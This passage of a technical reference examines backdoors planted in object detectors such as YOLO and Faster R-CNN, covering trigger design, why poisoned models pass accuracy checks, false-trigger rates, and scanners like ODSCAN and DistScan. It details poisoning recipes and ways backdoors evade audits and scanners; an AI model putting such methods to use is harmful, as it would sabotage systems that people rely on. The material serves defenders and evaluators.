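Two of the backdoored detectors score lower than the clean ones, by no more than 0.05 points, although the papers state that none do. Ma and colleagues attribute the backdoored detectors' gains to the additional training on clean pictures during the attack. If the clean detectors did not get the same extra training, that training could also have hidden a small loss from the backdoor.

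AP for "person", the class under attack, changed by at most 1.14 points, while AP for classes unrelated to the attack changed by up to 5.5. Ma and colleagues regard the changes in individual classes as negligible. The changes may well be random, but that cannot be checked with one training run per detector. If they are random, a buyer with a test set of this size (2,510 pictures) could not treat a loss of three or four points in an uncommon class as a warning.

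The results support the claim that the backdoor is hidden from a buyer who compares AP at an IoU of 0.5 on pictures without the shirt, but they don't justify the word "impossible". The papers don't report AP at stricter IoU thresholds for clean images, errors at a working confidence cut-off, or disagreements between the detectors. A validation set that happened to include the shirt could also have exposed the backdoor, although VOC's photographs are unlikely to contain it.

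### A person under an umbrella

People holding umbrellas, by contrast, are common in COCO. *CIS-BA*, the December 2025 paper that uses them as its trigger, defines the trigger by the positions of the two boxes, so any person and any umbrella can form it. The top of the person's box must be between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person's box must be within the umbrella's width.

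The attacker is an annotator who can change labels but not pictures and has no control over training. To create the misclassification backdoor, the attacker relabels the person as a "stop sign", and to create the disappearance backdoor, the attacker deletes the person's box. COCO has 3,645 suitable pairs in 1,779 of its 118,287 training images, which gives a poisoning rate of 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues trained YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 models from their official starting weights on the altered labels for 10 and 15 epochs.

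They measured these scores on COCO's validation images:

| Detector | Score | Clean | Misclassification | Disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | mAP@0.5 | 68.86 | 67.96 (−0.90) | 68.62 (−0.24) |
| YOLOv3 | mAP@0.5:0.95 | 53.70 | 53.23 (−0.47) | 53.48 (−0.22) |
| YOLOv8 | mAP@0.5 | 67.74 | 67.56 (−0.18) | 67.83 (+0.09) |
| YOLOv8 | mAP@0.5:0.95 | 51.22 | 51.00 (−0.22) | 51.20 (−0.02) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a user could hardly detect the backdoor from these scores. This is fair for three of the four detectors, whose scores at 0.5:0.95 fell by no more than 0.3 points, a difference that can occur between two clean COCO runs. The YOLOv3 misclassification detector's score fell by 0.47 points, which is more than chance would usually produce. But Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the clean detectors were also trained for the extra 10 or 15 epochs, so the extra training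 may explain part of the gap.

The paper also describes attacks that target the person and the umbrella together, for example by turning the umbrella into a "boat". It gives no clean scores for them.

### The triggers already in the validation set

*CIS-BA* calls the 5,000 validation images clean, and nobody has added a trigger to them. But they come from the same collection as the training images, so some must show people under umbrellas. The paper does not report how many do, or what the backdoored detectors output for them. The estimate that follows is this reference's own.

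At the rate found in the training images, the validation set would contain

$$5{,}000\times\frac{3{,}645}{118{,}287}\approx154$$

trigger pairs, in about 75 images. Suppose that each pair involves a different person, that a clean detector finds all 154 people and every stop sign without a false alarm, and that the backdoor works every time and changes nothing else.

With the disappearance backdoor, the detector would miss 154 of 11,573 people. Recall for "person" would fall by 1.3 points, and AP by about the same or slightly more, because false boxes would make up a larger share of the remaining detections. Averaged over 80 classes, this would lower mAP by about 0.02 points. The backdoor could therefore work on every person under an umbrella in the test set without visibly affecting the score. The 0.24 points that YOLOv3 lost must have come mostly from something else.

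The misclassification backdoor would cause the same 154 misses, and each missed person would also become a false stop sign. The validation set has only 75 real stop signs. If all 154 false stop signs rank above the real ones, precision never exceeds 75/229, or 0.33, and AP for "stop sign" falls from 1.00 to 0.33.

| False stop signs ranked above the real ones | AP for "stop sign" | Effect on mAP@0.5 |
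|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.85 | −0.18 points |
| 77 | 0.49 | −0.63 points |
| 154 | 0.33 | −0.84 points |

Adding the loss for "person" to the last row gives a drop of 0.86 points, close to the 0.90 that YOLOv3 actually lost. The backdoor may therefore have been visibly active during the test of its concealment, and averaging over 80 classes may have made the result look harmless. On the same assumptions, about a dozen confident false stop signs would be enough to explain YOLOv8's loss of 0.18 points.

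The match may be a coincidence. The two detectors would need to have reacted very differently to the same pictures, and other effects of the training could account for either loss. Several of the assumptions also make the estimate too high. No real detector finds every person or scores perfectly on stop signs. The backdoor may not work on small figures, since *CIS-BA* found no sign of it in the part of YOLOv3 that handles the smallest objects.

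The number of triggers is also uncertain. COCO's training labels include 11,430 umbrellas, according to an unofficial count posted by the GitHub user thelcrysis. At the same rate per image, the validation set should have 483, but it has only 413. Scaling by umbrellas instead of images gives about 130 trigger pairs. With 130 false stop signs ranked above the real ones, AP would be 0.37 and mAP would fall by 0.79 points, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact number.

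The AP for "stop sign" would answer the question, and Zhao and colleagues must have had it when they calculated the mean. Anyone repeating the experiment should report it, along with the number of people under umbrellas in the validation set and the detector's output for each one.

Per-class AP reveals false detections less clearly when the class is common. If the 154 false boxes were in a class with 11,573 real objects, they could lower its AP by only about 1.3 points. For a common class, the evaluator has to rely on the list of boxes that only the suspect detector returns.

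A data auditor would notice the same numbers. By the unofficial count, the training labels contain 1,982 stop signs. Adding 3,645 false ones would nearly triple the total, and almost two thirds of the objects labeled as stop signs would be people. Zhao and colleagues assume that the customer audits the data, and they present label-only poisoning as a way to pass that audit. It would pass an inspection of the pixels, but not a comparison of the class totals with those of the public dataset.

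### When the backdoor fires by mistake

A backdoor can also activate in scenes that only resemble its trigger. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of cases without a valid trigger in which the backdoor activates. Attackers want a low FTR because each false trigger is a visible error in an ordinary scene.

Zhao and colleagues measured it on three videos in which the person and umbrella moved in and out of the trigger position. These are the rates, in per cent, for the frames that did not meet the conditions:

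| Detector and backdoor | Video 7 (1,292 frames) | Video 8 (1,090 frames) | Video 9 (817 frames) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, misclassification | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.47 | 1.13 |
| YOLOv3, disappearance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.40 | 0.47 |
| YOLOv8, misclassification | 0.78 | 0.00 | 10.99 | 3.92 |
| YOLOv8, disappearance | 0.31 | 0.09 | 4.47 | 1.62 |

The paper gives the range as 0.47% to 3.92%, but those are averages over the videos. In video 9, YOLOv8 labelled the person as a stop sign in 10.99% of the frames, or about 90 of them. Zhao and colleagues found that these errors occurred when the boxes very nearly met the conditions, for example when one side of the person was just outside the umbrella's width. Video 9 was also the only one with the second of their two umbrellas, so the umbrella itself may have contributed.

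The 3,199 frames provide less evidence than 3,199 independent images would, because they amount to less than a minute of video at 60 frames per second and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The 90 false triggers could all come from a single 1.5-second stretch.

The T-shirt backdoor had similar lapses. Its trigger is the blue shirt and the bear together. When the wearer walked away from the camera, hiding the bear, the detector missed them in only 5 of 661 frames. In the 2025 paper, Ma and colleagues also tried three blue shirts with other patterns, and the detector missed the wearers in 0.42%, 14.5% and 0% of frames. They attribute the 14.5% to the training pictures, which included shirts of other colours with the same bear but no blue shirts with other patterns. The detector had learned that the shirt had to be blue, but not exactly which picture had to be on it.

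Some apparent false triggers of a disappearance backdoor may be ordinary misses, because clean detectors also sometimes fail to detect people, especially when an umbrella covers part of them. The evaluator should run a clean detector on the same frames and compare the two detectors' miss rates. False triggers of a misclassification backdoor are easier to interpret, because a clean detector will hardly ever label a person as a stop sign.

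### Testing near-misses

A researcher who knows the trigger can test its limits by changing one part at a time. For the T-shirt, this means testing the right colour without the bear, the bear on another colour, and the right colour with a different picture. For the umbrella, the person could hold it to one side, carry it closed, stand next to someone else's, or stand in front of one lying open on the ground. The researcher should also test the person and the umbrella separately.

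When the trigger depends on position, the evaluator should record how far each scene is from meeting the conditions, not just whether it meets them, and report how often the backdoor fires at each distance. A backdoor that fires in 11% of scenes just outside the boundary and 0% of those farther out is different from one that fires in 2% of all scenes with umbrellas, even if their average rates are the same.

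The unit of counting should be the scene, not the frame. If a backdoor fires in a share $f$ of independent scenes, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, an evaluator needs 26 scenes at video 9's rate of 10.99%, 264 at a rate of 1.13%, and 636 at 0.47%. If no event occurs in 300 scenes, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

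### Ordinary scenes and an unknown trigger

A buyer does not know the trigger and so cannot design near-misses, but can check whether the detector behaves unusually in certain kinds of ordinary scene. If the trigger consists of objects labelled in the dataset, the buyer can use the annotations to sort the test images.

For "person" and "umbrella", the evaluator would split the images into those with an umbrella and those without, and calculate recall for people in each group. Suppose the images with umbrellas contain 1,000 people, and a clean detector finds 700 of them. If a disappearance backdoor hides 154 of those 700, recall falls from 70% to 55% in this group, but by only 1.3 points over the whole validation set.

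The clean detector is essential here, because context affects ordinary detectors too. An umbrella may hide a face, or may appear mostly in crowded street scenes where people are hard to find. The evaluator should therefore look at how much more recall the suspect detector loses in one group than in the other:

$$D=(R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{suspect}})_{\text{with}}-(R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{suspect}})_{\text{without}}$$

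In the example, $D$ is about 15 points. A detector that was slightly worse everywhere would have a $D$ near zero.

With 80 classes there are 80 × 79 = 6,320 such comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a clean detector would produce about 316 false alarms. The evaluator should therefore sort the results by size and look at the images behind the largest ones, or confirm them on a second set of images.

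Some comparisons will have too little data. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), a replication of a study on how image models rely on context, counted COCO images in which two classes occur together or apart. In its training set, 2,180 images showed skis with a person, and only 29 showed skis without one. Recall measured on those 29 images would be very imprecise, and a validation set of 5,000 images would have even fewer of them.

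Sorting by class also works only for things the dataset labels. COCO has a class for umbrellas but none for T-shirts, colours, weather or gestures. To find such a trigger, the evaluator has to look through the disagreements between the two detectors and notice what the pictures have in common. Footage from the place where the detector will operate is best for this, because it shows what people there wear and carry. But if nobody in the footage wears anything like the blue shirt with the bear, the two detectors may agree on every frame.

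## Inspecting the model for signs of a backdoor

A specialist can look for a backdoor without waiting for the trigger to appear in an image. With access to the network's weights, they can search for a pattern that acts like a trigger. If they can see only the candidate boxes, they can check whether poisoned training has biased the detector toward certain classes. Either test can reveal a backdoor in a detector that has a good mAP on clean images, but each depends on assumptions about the attack or the training data.

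### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, starts from the effect the attacker wants. The specialist picks a victim class and a target class, say "person" and "car", and collects some clean pictures of people. A program puts a patch on each picture and adjusts the patch step by step until the network reports cars instead. For an image classifier $f$, the program looks for

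$$\min_{m,p}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f(x'),t)\big]+\beta\lVert m\rVert_1,\qquad x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,p$$

where $p$ is the pattern, $m$ is a mask that sets where the pattern covers the picture $x$, and $t$ is the target class. The loss $L$ is small when the network answers $t$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for a larger patch. The program repeats the search for other pairs of classes. Some patch will fool almost any network, so success alone proves little. But in a backdoored network, one pair of classes should need an unusually small patch, because training has already taught the network the shortcut.

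*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) gives three reasons why this search is harder for detectors: objects can be anywhere in the picture, the network has many outputs, and those outputs go through further processing steps. One such step, NMS, either keeps or deletes each box, so a slight improvement in the patch may not change the final output. Methods for detectors therefore work on the candidate boxes before NMS.

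In *Django*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) examined a detector with a misclassification backdoor and found that the real trigger changed only about 10 of the 84 candidate boxes around an object. If a program searching for the trigger averages the loss over all 84 boxes, the roughly 74 unaffected ones determine how the patch changes, and the search fails. With disappearance backdoors, the average loss can be low even when the patch doesn't work. In one detector, 85% of the boxes around the object already counted as background without the trigger, so the average loss started low. In another, it fell below 0.1 although the patch had not hidden a single object.

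Django therefore gives each candidate box its own weight:

$$w_k=\text{IoU}(b_k,b^*)\times\varphi(p_k^{\gamma};\mu,\sigma)$$

Here $b_k$ is the candidate box, $b^*$ the object's true box, $p_k$ the current confidence in the target class, $\gamma$ a fixed exponent, and $\varphi$ a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$. At first the curve is so wide that confidence hardly affects the weight. As the search goes on, the program narrows the curve and moves its centre upwards. Boxes about to change class then get the most weight, and those that have already changed or barely react get less.

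Django also reduces the number of class pairs to test, because searching all 6,320 pairs in COCO takes too long. Shen and colleagues observed that a backdoored network is biased towards the target class even on clean pictures of the victim class. They kept only the pairs that show this bias, which cut the average number for COCO to 93.

### ODSCAN's search

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ODSCAN*, developed a related method that covers more kinds of backdoor. It treats background as one more class. A disappearance then turns an object into background, a phantom object turns background into an object, and a shifted box does both at once. The search has four steps:

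1. The program puts random patches on and near objects in clean pictures, records which classes the network drifts towards, and keeps the five most suspicious class pairs.
2. For each pair, it adjusts a patch to push all the relevant candidate boxes towards the target class.
3. After a warm-up, it weights each box by its confidence in the target class, so that the search concentrates on the boxes that respond.
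4. It reports a backdoor if the finished patch works on at least 60% of the pictures and produces the target class with a confidence of at least 0.8.

The last step is needed because patches can fool clean detectors more than half the time, though usually with lower confidence.

ODSCAN assumes that the trigger is a small patch and affects objects close to it. It requires the model's weights and about 20 clean images per class. Django requires only ten images per class, but it searches for a fixed polygon and covers only misclassification and disappearance. Both methods can miss a backdoor outside these limits.

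The limits can be hard to predict. Cheng, Shen and colleagues also tested ODSCAN on backdoors whose trigger was a pair of ordinary objects in the same picture, with no patch. It found 39 of 40, apparently because it could build a patch that resembled one of the two objects. Those detectors were trained on artificial pictures of traffic signs. A trigger that depends on how two objects are placed, like the person under the umbrella, could be harder to imitate.

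Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, add that trigger reconstruction can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class, or when the trigger looks like normal image content. They also describe "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a network learns from clean data, such as linking cows with grass. Reconstruction may find such a shortcut in a detector that has no backdoor, so finding one reveals a weakness but isn't evidence that anyone planted it.

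### Results on the TrojAI detectors

Both methods were tested mainly on detectors from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. NIST trained clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted programs to tell the two kinds apart. Two rounds were on object detection.

Django's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was between 0.875 and 1.00 across six combinations of dataset and architecture, covering 168 detectors in total. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored detector gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

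ODSCAN classified 94.7% of the public TrojAI detectors correctly, flagging 95.3% of the backdoored ones and 5.9% of the clean ones. Four methods adapted from image classification got between 56% and 62% right. ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds per detector, compared with an average of 50 hours for several older methods.

NIST's private test set is a better check, because the teams could not inspect its models. In the later round, ODSCAN reached an AUROC of 0.926, against 0.763 for the next best entry. But teams could resubmit roughly every twelve hours, so they could still adjust their programs to the test set by trial and error. Reese and colleagues mention this risk, and NIST kept a third set of models to measure it.

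Cheng, Shen and colleagues report that they came second in the earlier round with a score of 0.951, behind an entry with 0.963. But the programme's final report credits Purdue University, where most of them worked, with a score of 0.96, so the university may have had more than one entry.

Another approach is to train a program to recognise backdoored networks from their weights. This requires many similar networks already known to be backdoored or clean, and is harder with large networks. According to Cheng, Shen and colleagues, the best such entry in the later round reached only 0.694.

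### How NIST built and admitted those detectors

A high score is weak evidence that a program can find backdoors if the backdoored detectors are obviously bad, because the program could succeed by recognising poor training. Reese and colleagues call low accuracy and misclassification major confounders. Many false alarms in TrojAI were ordinary errors that looked like the effect of a trigger. NIST therefore tried to make all its models as accurate as possible.

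For the object-detection rounds, NIST started from public pre-trained models instead of random weights. The first round used COCO. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists 144 training detectors for that round, half of them poisoned, and the final report counts 432 detectors including the test sets. For the second round, NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* describes two image sources: invented traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and aerial photographs. The detectors were SSD (a one-stage model), Faster R-CNN and DETR.

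The triggers in the second round could change an object's class, delete its box, shift the box by its own length, or add a box around the trigger. Some worked only with a particular location, colour, texture or shape. NIST also added invalid forms of triggers to training pictures, and added triggers to the training data of clean models, leaving the labels unchanged in both cases. A detector trained on pictures of a trigger such as a red square was therefore not necessarily backdoored, which made the test harder and more realistic.

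NIST did not release every detector it trained. Its final report lists 1,119 unreleased models from the second round, some of them spares and others rejected. NIST says the rejected models missed its criteria for accuracy or attack success rate, but neither this explanation nor the page for the second round gives the numerical limits. The programme's own software, described in *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020), has only a general rule for classifiers, which must perform "as expected by the user" on normal inputs and reach an attack success rate that the attacker chooses. The software also measures accuracy separately on clean examples of the attacked classes, which would reveal damage that an overall average can hide.

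Cheng, Shen and colleagues write that the TrojAI detectors have an mAP and an attack success rate above 0.9. This is hard to believe for COCO, where the clean YOLO detectors in *CIS-BA* scored below 0.7 even at an IoU of 0.5. Reese and colleagues also mention a set of detectors with a clean mAP below 0.66. They found that higher mAP went with lower accuracy in identifying backdoors, so results on weak detectors may overstate how well a method works. Each released model comes with a file of its final performance statistics, so anyone who tests a new method on these detectors can compare and report the clean scores of both groups instead of relying on a general claim.

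### Disagreement between two stages

A two-stage detector first scores each proposal for whether it contains an object, then classifies it. Poisoning can affect one stage more than the other. With a disappearance backdoor, for instance, the first stage might still mark a pedestrian as an object while the second classifies the same box as background.

Module inconsistency analysis, which Zhang, Liang and Li published in 2024, measures this disagreement for each proposal and reports a backdoor if the average exceeds a threshold. It does not work on one-stage detectors such as YOLO.

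Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who developed DistScan, tested this method on Faster R-CNN detectors with backdoors that affect the whole scene. On VOC, it classified 75% of the detectors correctly on average. The AUROC varied widely:

| Effect of the backdoor | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom objects appear everywhere | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All objects disappear | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Every object gets the target class | 0.91 | 0.40 |

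Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal is unreliable, and suggest that these attacks corrupt both stages at once, so that the stages no longer disagree. But an AUROC of 0.00 means that practically every backdoored detector had a *lower* inconsistency score than every clean one. The score therefore separated the two groups almost perfectly, and the method missed all 36 phantom-object detectors because it flagged only high scores.

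The same seems to have happened to some of the disappearance detectors. On VOC, 14 of the 18 scored above every clean detector, but the AUROC was only 0.79, so the other four must have scored below nearly all the clean ones. A test for unusual scores in either direction might therefore have done much better, although it would need clean detectors to set the normal range. It would help less with the misclassification backdoor on COCO, where the method flagged 15 of the 18 backdoored detectors but also 12 of the 18 clean ones.

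### Counting classes before NMS

DistScan turns the bias that Django used to choose class pairs into a general test that needs neither two stages nor a guess about the trigger. It runs clean images through the detector and collects the candidate boxes before NMS, leaving out those with a confidence below 0.0005. It then calculates the proportion of the remaining boxes predicted as each class, $P$, and compares it with $Q$, the share of each class in the training data.

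The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M_i=\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. A value above a chosen threshold counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Suppose a detector has three classes, and the specialist collects 10,000 candidate boxes from each of two detectors:

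| | Person | Car | Dog | Divergence from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Clean detector | 52% | 29% | 19% | 0.0003 |
| Backdoored detector | 70% | 18% | 12% | 0.030 |

For the backdoored detector, the midpoints $M$ are 60%, 24% and 16%. The first sum is 0.0312 and the second is 0.0294, so the divergence is half their total, or 0.030. That is about a hundred times the clean detector's value, and any threshold between the two values would separate the detectors.

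mAP can miss such a shift because NMS removes many of these boxes and most of the rest rank too low to matter. But they still show which classes the network tends to guess when it is unsure.

Wang and colleagues found that the shift usually matches the attack. Backdoors that produce a target class made that class more common among the candidates, and those that hide a class made it rarer. Scene-wide phantom and disappearance backdoors changed the shares of many classes. This suggests that DistScan measures an effect of the poisoning and not just random differences between detectors.

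### Results of DistScan

The main experiment tested DistScan on 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN detectors trained on VOC or COCO. Each of the four combinations of architecture and dataset had 18 clean detectors and 18 for each of three scene-wide backdoors. DistScan's accuracy averaged 96.99%, with a low of 91.67%, and it found 204 of the 216 backdoored detectors.

ODSCAN found none of them, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its search for a single-coloured patch that turns one class into another.

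That explanation does not account for ODSCAN's own tests, which included the backdoor that gives every object the target class. Cheng, Shen and colleagues found 29 of 30 detectors with this backdoor, while Wang and colleagues found 0 of 72 with the same method. The equations in *ODSCAN* also allow a whole pattern to vary, not just its colour. Wang and colleagues may have run software that was simpler than the published method, or the images may explain the difference, since ODSCAN's successes came from artificial traffic signs. Until someone runs the same software on both sets of detectors, Wang and colleagues' result is weak evidence that trigger reconstruction cannot find these backdoors.

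In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested 360 more detectors in 18 new settings on VOC. The new settings included YOLOv8, DETR and the attacks by Chan and colleagues that affect individual objects. DistScan had a mean AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN and 0.73 for module inconsistency, and scored best in every setting. The module inconsistency mean can come only from settings with a two-stage detector, so the three means do not cover the same cases.

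DistScan's mean fell from 0.97 in the first experiment to 0.87. That drop matters more to a buyer than DistScan's lead over other methods. It means a clean detector looks more suspicious than a backdoored one in about 13% of random pairs, up from 3%.

### A threshold for a buyer

Wang and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same detectors they were testing, and they seem to have used a different threshold for each kind of backdoor. They used the same 18 clean YOLOv5 detectors for COCO in three comparisons, and one of these detectors was classified as backdoored in the disappearance test but not in the other two. That could only happen if the threshold or the test pictures changed. A buyer doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect, so they need one threshold for all of them.

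A fairer way is to set the threshold from clean detectors alone, for example at the highest divergence among them. Based on the published results, DistScan would still have found at least 200 of the 216 backdoored detectors (93%) this way, so choosing the thresholds afterwards made only a limited difference. In 11 of the 12 settings, the chosen threshold was already above the divergences of all 18 clean detectors, so lowering it to the highest of these would have found at least as many backdoors. In the remaining setting, the AUROC of 0.99 implies that two to four backdoored detectors had a lower divergence than the highest clean one and would have been missed.

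Getting the clean detectors is the harder problem. The estimate uses 18 for each dataset and architecture, far more than most buyers could train. Even with 18, the next clean detector has a 1 in 19 chance of exceeding all of them, a false alarm rate of about 5%. If 10 of every 1,000 detectors on the market had a backdoor, the test would flag about 9 of those and 52 clean ones. A flagged detector would then have a 15% chance of being backdoored, which would justify further investigation but not an accusation against the seller.

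DistScan's settings also have to suit the detector. For YOLOv5, the published version uses random whole pictures. For Faster R-CNN, it uses crops that each contain a single object, ten per class. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, when one setting changes:

| Setting | YOLOv5, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 100.00 | 96.30 | 96.30 | 95.37 |
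| Crops and whole pictures swapped | 88.89 | 95.37 | 67.59 | 68.52 |
| No minimum confidence | 100.00 | 96.30 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Minimum confidence 0.001 | 96.30 | 96.30 | 96.30 | 67.59 |
| Minimum confidence 0.01 | 91.67 | 97.22 | 75.93 | 75.93 |

YOLOv5 tolerates most of these changes, but Faster R-CNN does not. On COCO, raising the minimum confidence from 0.0005 to 0.001 reduced performance by 28 percentage points. Wang and colleagues give sensible reasons for their choices, such as that the second stage of Faster R-CNN learns from individual objects rather than whole scenes, but they selected the settings using these same detectors. Anyone scanning a different architecture would first need clean and backdoored examples of it to find settings that work.

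### Detectors that only had to be good enough

Backdoored detectors needed only a clean mAP@0.5 above 0.6 to qualify, so they could be much less accurate than a clean detector. The clean Faster R-CNN that Ma and colleagues trained on VOC scored 79.8 out of 100, so a similar detector could have lost almost 20 points and still qualified. A buyer with a clean detector for comparison would have rejected it for its low accuracy, without testing for a backdoor.

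Some of DistScan's success might therefore come from detecting damage, because a badly trained detector may also guess some classes too often. The clean detectors differed in learning rate, batch size and seed, which rules out the simplest version of this objection. General damage would also not explain why the target class in particular became more common. A stronger test would include clean detectors that score just above 0.6 because of short training. It would also help to repeat the test with only the backdoored detectors that pass a non-inferiority test against clean ones, to see whether the 96.99% holds.

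The backdoors also had to be strong enough to bring mAP@0.5 close to zero. A backdoor that hides only people wearing a certain T-shirt changes much less of what the network has to learn, and may shift the class proportions less.

### Knowing the class frequencies

DistScan needs the class frequencies of the detector's training data. Anyone can count these from the labels in COCO or VOC, but if the dataset is private, the buyer has to ask the seller for them.

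A wrong belief about the class frequencies in the training data can make a clean detector look backdoored. In the three-class example, suppose 70% of the objects in the training data were people, and a clean detector's candidates match this share exactly. If the buyer believes the share was 50%, with 30% cars and 20% dogs, the divergence is 0.030, the same as for the backdoored detector. A buyer who estimates the frequencies from their own cameras could easily make an error of this size.

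A dishonest seller could cause the opposite error on purpose by supplying frequencies that match the detector's output, so the frequencies are useful evidence only if they come from someone other than the person under suspicion. Poisoned labels cause a similar problem even if whoever supplies the frequencies is honest. If an attacker has relabelled objects as people and the buyer takes the reference from those annotation files, the reference already contains part of the shift that DistScan should detect.

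A specialist could avoid the question by comparing candidate proportions between detectors instead of with the labels, but this again requires several clean detectors trained on the same data.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners may fix many of these problems, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that no efficient scanner can find every possible backdoor. Their proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography and related fields, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve.

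The result for an observer with full access covers two simple kinds of model. In the first, called random Fourier features, the first layer's weights are drawn at random and training adjusts only the final layer. The attacker trains the final layer as usual on honest data but draws the random weights in a special way that hides a secret. Anyone who knows the secret can change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. Without the secret, telling these weights from honest random ones is as hard as solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible, even for a specialist who has all the weights and the training data. The second kind is a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, and the argument for it depends on a different hard problem.

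Neither model resembles Faster R-CNN or YOLO, which train many layers, and the results of ODSCAN and DistScan suggest that specialized scanners can find many of the published detector backdoors. But the proofs rule out a general guarantee, so a scanner that finds every known attack on detectors may still miss one built to be hidden.

The signature-based backdoor is hidden only from observers without access to the model's internals, but it applies far more broadly. Its extra component does not depend on how the original model works, so the method should work for detectors as well as classifiers. DistScan would then get the same candidate boxes from the altered detector as from the original, and the divergence it measures would not change.

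A specialist with the model file might still spot the extra component. Reese and colleagues point out that most buyers receive a well-known architecture, and that comparing the delivered network with the published definition is fairly easy. If the attacker can build the same check into the weights of the standard architecture, the comparison will not reveal it.

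## Testing what happens when the trigger appears

A backdoor that has passed every inspection still has to change the detector's output when the trigger appears. The operator then has a chance to notice it, by eye or with software that checks each frame. Researchers study this with triggered images, which are test images with the trigger added. The scores they use mostly measure whether the attack worked, but a successful attack can range from nearly invisible to impossible to miss.

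### One missing person or a whole street

A disappearance backdoor like the one Chan and colleagues built removes one pedestrian's box and leaves the other detections unchanged. Ordinary detectors also miss people, so a miss in a single frame is weak evidence of a backdoor, but a long gap is more suspicious. *CIS-BA* tested its umbrella trigger on six videos of 11 to 32 seconds, with the trigger present throughout. In every video, the disappearance detectors missed the person in at least 96% of the frames. Software that follows people from frame to frame could flag someone who loses their box for ten seconds without leaving the picture, if it had detected them before they raised the umbrella. With the misclassification backdoor, the operator would see a box labelled "stop sign" moving with the person.

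A person hidden by the backdoor may also leave a weak box below the confidence cut-off. In Chan and colleagues' tests, the average confidence for people was above 0.75 without the trigger and below 0.22 with it. A system with a cut-off of 0.5 discards the weak boxes, but a monitor could log them. The monitor would have to separate them from ordinary clutter, since more than 80% of the weak boxes scored below 0.15. Raising the cut-off would not help against a generation backdoor, because the false people had an average confidence above 0.95.

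Other backdoors affect the whole picture. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, describe two that work wherever in the scene the trigger appears. SPONGE floods the output with false boxes, and BLINDING makes the detector treat nearly everything as background. They measured these mAP@0.5:0.95 scores on COCO:

| Detector | Backdoor | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
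| Faster R-CNN | None | 37.4 | 33.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | SPONGE | 35.8 | 0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | BLINDING | 36.0 | 6.6 |
| YOLOv5 | None | 35.3 | 32.6 |
| YOLOv5 | SPONGE | 34.5 | 2.1 |
| YOLOv5 | BLINDING | 34.1 | 8.5 |

mAP collapses in both cases, although one screen would be full of boxes and the other almost empty. An operator could hardly overlook the first. The second would stand out on a busy street but not on an empty road at night.

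The effect may also come and go from frame to frame. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues used a real basketball as the trigger and filmed it from one to five metres away, the backdoor worked in 40.5% to 98.0% of frames, depending on the distance. At the lower rate, the boxes for a whole street could vanish and return many times within a few seconds. The operator would know that something was wrong but might not connect it with the ball, because the errors also occur away from it.

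### A detector that suddenly slows down

SPONGE also slows detection, because NMS compares boxes in pairs. For $n$ boxes, it needs up to $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. The table shows the average time to process one triggered COCO image.

| Detector | Processor | Clean detector | SPONGE | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | CPU | 99 ms | 691 ms | 7 times |
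| YOLOv5 | RTX 3090 | 6.3 ms | 137.5 ms | 22 times |
| YOLOv5 | RTX 4090 | 5.1 ms | 114.3 ms | 22 times |
| Faster R-CNN | CPU | 1,938 ms | 20,410 ms | 11 times |
| Faster R-CNN | RTX 3090 | 94 ms | 864 ms | 9 times |
| Faster R-CNN | RTX 4090 | 77 ms | 754 ms | 10 times |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues give the average slowdown as 7 to 10 times. They averaged the times in milliseconds, so the slow CPU dominates the result and obscures the much larger slowdown of YOLOv5 on graphics cards. Their average speed of 17.4 frames per second for YOLOv5 under attack is actually the sum of the speeds on the three processors. The correct mean is 5.8.

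At 30 frames per second, a detector has 33 milliseconds to process each frame. YOLOv5 on an RTX 3090 normally takes about 6 milliseconds, so a jump to 138 milliseconds would make the system fall behind immediately. An alarm on processing time or the number of candidate boxes would detect this without knowledge of the trigger. Crowded scenes also produce more boxes, so the operator should set the alarm's threshold using busy footage. The alarm would not detect BLINDING, which produces fewer boxes. A detector without NMS would probably not slow down this way.

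### What counts as a success

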